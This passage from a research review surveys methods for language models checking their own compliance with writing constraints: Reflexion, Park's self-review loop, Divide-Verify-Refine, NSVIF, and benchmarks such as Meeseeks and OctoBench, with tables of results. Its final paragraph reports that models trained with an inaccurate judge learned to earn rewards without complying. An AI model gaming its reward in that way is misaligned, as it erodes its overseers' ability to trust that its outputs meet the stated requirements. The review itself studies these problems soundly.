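Zhang and colleagues tested Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its response and then rewrites it. On prompts with six constraints, the share of fully compliant responses rose from 25.3% to 25.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 6.3% to 5.8% for Mistral 7B. Three small models, each shown a response and a single constraint, correctly judged whether the response met the constraint between 53% and 57% of the time. Current models judge far more accurately, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

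Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, designed a more careful loop for Llama-3.3-70B. The model first checks its response for structural faults such as repetition, then scores it on the task and on each type of constraint, using a separate prompt for each. Park found that full rewrites often dropped correct parts, so the model edits only the parts criticised in the review.

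This is only partly self-review. The model judges most of the constraints itself, but a tool counts characters for length limits and a stronger model extracts the constraints from the request.

The gains levelled off after about three rounds, so Park limited the loop to three. But Park measured those gains by GPT-4o-mini's preference for the revised text over the first draft, not by the number of constraints met. It preferred the revised text in 65.8% of comparisons when it considered both quality and instruction following. Park made these comparisons only where the framework had improved compliance, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a review succeeds. Llama scored its final version above its first in 11,686 of 30,000 cases (39%).

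Park's compliance figures measure how well Llama followed instructions after training on the revised texts. Its score rose from 61.7% to 64.3% on IFEval and from 25.0% to 35.0% on Multi-IF. Training on the output of a simpler loop, with no structural check or scoring guide, gave 61.4% and 23.3%, slightly below the original scores. However, Park trained on only the 11,686 successful revisions from the full framework, but on all 30,000 texts from the simpler loop. Discarding the failures could explain much of the difference.

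### When something else names the failures

Results are better when the model doesn't have to find its own failures. *Meeseeks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of more than 700 tasks in Chinese and English. After each response, an automated evaluator identifies the parts that fail and returns them as feedback, and the model tries again. Even after 20 turns, nearly all the models still performed below what Wang and colleagues considered optimal.

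Meeseeks therefore tests whether a model can repair violations, not whether it can detect them. A model could do well on it without being able to detect any of its own violations. Unless the evaluator was wrong, the failures that remain after 20 turns aren't due to missed violations. In DeCRIM, Mistral 7B also had trouble repairing violations, even when given a program's verdicts.

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) gave models feedback on the constraints their code had to meet. After one round, the share of fully compliant answers rose from 63.0% to 71.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 62.1% to 70.6% for GPT-4o. The study calls this self-repair, but the models had diagnostic feedback to work from.

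*OctoBench* (2026) took coding-agent tasks on which models had failed some checks and added those checks to the user's request as explicit constraints. ChatGLM-4.6's success rate rose by 16.8 percentage points from 21.4%, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 7.2 points. The study suggests that Claude's remaining failures came from deeper logical flaws rather than overlooked instructions. If so, telling a model which rule it broke will help strong models less than weak ones.

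The gains should be smaller when the model has to find the failures itself. If each response has one violation and the reviewer detects 60% of them, an eight-point gain from perfect feedback shrinks to about five points, before subtracting the damage from false alarms. The gain is smaller still for responses with several violations, because the reviewer has to find every one.

### Replacing the model's verdict with a tool's

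Researchers compared a model's own criticism with a reliable outside check on reasoning and planning problems before they did so on writing constraints. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024), by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, tested GPT-4 on planning problems, graph colouring (colouring a network so that no two connected points match) and the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24). GPT-4's performance fell sharply when it criticised its own answers and improved when a sound verifier, which never accepts a wrong answer, checked them. Most of the benefit remained when GPT-4 received no detailed criticism and just tried again until the verifier accepted an answer. The results are dated as a measure of GPT-4's abilities, but they separate two functions of an outside check, deciding when to stop and explaining what is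 wrong.

Zhang and colleagues apply outside checks to writing. To show how self-review can fail, they give the example of a request for a statement about fashion in fewer than 100 words. The response has 125 words, but the model's feedback puts the count at 85 and marks the constraint as satisfied. A program that splits the text into words can't make this counting error, so it can catch violations that a model unable to count would approve.

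Their method, Divide-Verify-Refine, works as follows:

1. **Divide.** The model splits the request into constraints, picks one of 21 tools for each, and fills in the settings. "At least five sentences" becomes a sentence counter with a minimum of five.
2. **Verify.** Each tool checks the response. If it finds a violation, it returns a message that describes the error and the repair, for example that the response has only two bullet points and needs two more.
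3. **Refine.** The model receives the message for one broken constraint, along with examples of earlier successful repairs of the same type. If the tool accepts the new version, it replaces the old one and the repair joins the stock of examples. All the tools then check the text again.

The loop ends when the text passes every tool's check or when five repairs in a row have failed. In step 3, the method accepts a version that fixes the target constraint even if it breaks another, and the next round of checks will catch the new violation. The loop could in principle never end if fixing each of two constraints keeps breaking the other, because each successful repair resets the count of failures.

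The table gives the percentage of responses that met all six constraints in a prompt, with 1,000 prompts per model.

| What the model gets | Mistral 7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 6.3 | 25.3 | 35.9 |
| Its own reflections (Reflexion) | 5.8 | 25.7 | 36.1 |
| No feedback, but tools pick the best of five drafts | 6.8 | 36.3 | 50.7 |
| Tools report only whether everything passed | 10.7 | 37.2 | 52.1 |
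| Tools name the broken constraint | 18.1 | 43.2 | 61.3 |
| Divide-Verify-Refine | 23.4 | 49.6 | 64.2 |

For the two Llama models, nearly half of the total improvement came from letting tools choose among several drafts, which agrees with the result on GPT-4 and the sound verifier. Mistral gained almost nothing that way, presumably because it so rarely wrote a compliant draft. It needed feedback on its errors. When the prompt banned commas, a constraint for which the tool also points out each comma, Mistral's compliance rose from 24% to 73%.

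Without review, GPT-4-Turbo met all six constraints in 42.6% of its responses. Llama-3.1-8B did better with Divide-Verify-Refine, but it also had the advantage of five worked examples in its prompt, while GPT-4-Turbo had none. Without examples or review, Llama met all six constraints in 6.3% of its responses.

Half or more of the small models' responses still failed, partly because the models themselves had to work out which constraints to check. Llama-3.1-8B selected 87.5% of the tools it needed and Mistral 81.4%, and a constraint goes unchecked if the model doesn't select a tool for it. Llama-3.1-70B selected 96.4%, so its remaining failures probably came more from failed repairs.

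Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberately unreliable tools. When they added random errors with a standard deviation of 20 words to a counter for limits of 10 to 100 words, the share of word limits met fell from 88.0% to 81.5%, still well above the 68.2% for unreviewed drafts. For limits of three to five sentences, an error of four sentences removed most of the benefit. A rough count is therefore better than none, unless its error is about as large as the limit itself.

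The method took about 34 seconds per response for Mistral, compared with 6 for a single draft. Reflexion took 21 seconds and produced no improvement. The revised texts scored about as well as the originals on automatic measures of readability and coherence.

### What code can decide

The 21 tools cover much the same constraints as IFEval, including word counts, forbidden words, JSON format and response language. For programming, Harada and colleagues used Pylint, an existing program that checks Python code against style rules such as a maximum of 79 characters per line.

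A language model can write some of this code. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the 21 tools, and 20 worked correctly. The other one, which checked whether a text had a title, failed when the title was blank.

Other constraints need a model for at least part of the check:

- **Topic and sentiment.** A trained classifier can judge these, and Zhang and colleagues used such classifiers as tools. On 500 prompts that specified both, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that complied rose from 68.6% to 94.6%. A classifier makes mistakes too, so some of the "compliant" responses may only have satisfied the classifier.
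- **Counts within a part of the text.** For "two sentences in each bullet point", something has to find the bullet points before a program can count. That is easy if they start with a standard symbol and harder if the constraint is about "each argument". Zhang and colleagues left out constraints that depend on each other in this way.
- **Budget ceilings.** A program can add up the costs if the draft lists them in a regular format. Deciding whether the draft has left out a cost takes judgement.
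- **Tone, humour and clarity.** These remain for a person or a judge model.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes NSVIF, a system in which a model extracts the constraints and writes a logical formula for how they combine, such as "A and either B or C". The model then classifies each constraint by whether code can decide it. It writes a short Python program for each constraint that code can decide and a question for a judge model for each of the others. A solver (a program for logical formulas) combines the results into one verdict on the text.

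Su and colleagues tested it on 820 English texts, 429 of which broke at least one constraint. They created the non-compliant cases by altering instructions, so some of the texts have the right topic and tone but miss a required word count. They treat "compliant" as the positive class, so a missed violation is a "false positive" in their tables. The table below converts their counts into the share of non-compliant texts detected and the share of compliant texts wrongly rejected. Every row uses GPT-4.1.

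| Verifier | Non-compliant texts detected | Compliant texts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model with two examples | 19% | 0.5% |
| Judge with an automatically improved, step-by-step prompt | 90% | 44% |
| Several roles that debate the verdict | 73% | 15% |
| NSVIF without checker programs | 81% | 13% |
| NSVIF | 95% | 5% |

The plain judge approved four out of five non-compliant texts. The improved prompt caught most of them but also rejected almost half of the compliant texts, and in a revision loop each wrong rejection would lead to an unnecessary rewrite. Checking each constraint separately and leaving the logic to a solver was a better compromise, and adding generated code removed most of the remaining wrong approvals and wrong rejections. GPT-4.1 often estimated word counts instead of counting the words.

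A reasoning model narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The published precision and recall imply that DeepSeek-R1, as a plain judge, detected about 88% of the non-compliant texts and rejected about 29% of the compliant ones. With NSVIF, it detected about 96% but still rejected about 25%, because it was too strict about topic and tone. Topic and tone were the only constraints in the test that code couldn't check, and Su and colleagues had chosen them as the least subjective. A more subjective requirement, such as "funny and mean", would probably be harder to judge.

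GPT-4.1 missed 23 violations with NSVIF, all because it altered the text when passing it to the checker program instead of copying it, and the altered version complied. Having a program pass the text along unchanged should prevent this. Most of the false alarms came from the judge model's verdicts on topic and tone.

When a weak model writes the checking code, the results can be worse than with no code. GPT-4o-mini found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions but put at least one in the wrong group in 508. For example, it tried to check whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". When NSVIF used GPT-4o-mini, it rejected about three quarters of the compliant texts. Checker programs that a person has written and tested in advance avoid much of this risk, but they cover only the constraints that person thought of.

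Su and colleagues then used NSVIF's verdicts to guide revision. They picked nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed, each with two to ten constraints. When they told GPT-4.1 which constraint it had broken and how, its text passed NSVIF's check in fewer than five rounds for all nine. When they told it only that the text had failed, three of the nine still failed after 15 rounds, and a fourth took 11 rounds to pass. The sample is tiny and success meant passing NSVIF's own check, but the result agrees with the larger comparison by Zhang and colleagues, so a reviewer should report which constraint the draft breaks and by how much.

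### Whether training helps

IF-Critic and DeCRIM's trained Mistral critic both showed that training can improve a separate reviewer. It is less clear whether training makes a model better at reviewing its own drafts.

Zhang and colleagues used their loop to produce training data. They paired a model's first response with the revised one whenever the share of constraints met differed by more than 0.4, then trained the model to prefer the better response. On prompts with six constraints and no worked examples, the share of fully compliant first drafts rose from 3.7% to 12.9% for Mistral and from 6.3% to 17.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. With one constraint, it rose from about 60% to about 85% for both. The training relied on tools to judge compliance, and the test measured the models' writing rather than their reviewing. Like Park's results, these show that a review loop can help train a model to write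 more compliant text, which leaves fewer violations for any reviewer to find.

Accurate verdicts matter at least as much in training as in review, because rewarding a response with a missed violation teaches the model to write more like it, rather than just leaving one draft uncorrected. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) compared models trained only on constraints that a program can verify with models trained on a mixture that also included constraints scored by a judge model. The models trained only on program-checked constraints did better, even though the mixture was more varied. The judge missed too many bad responses, so the models trained on the mixture learned to earn rewards without complying.
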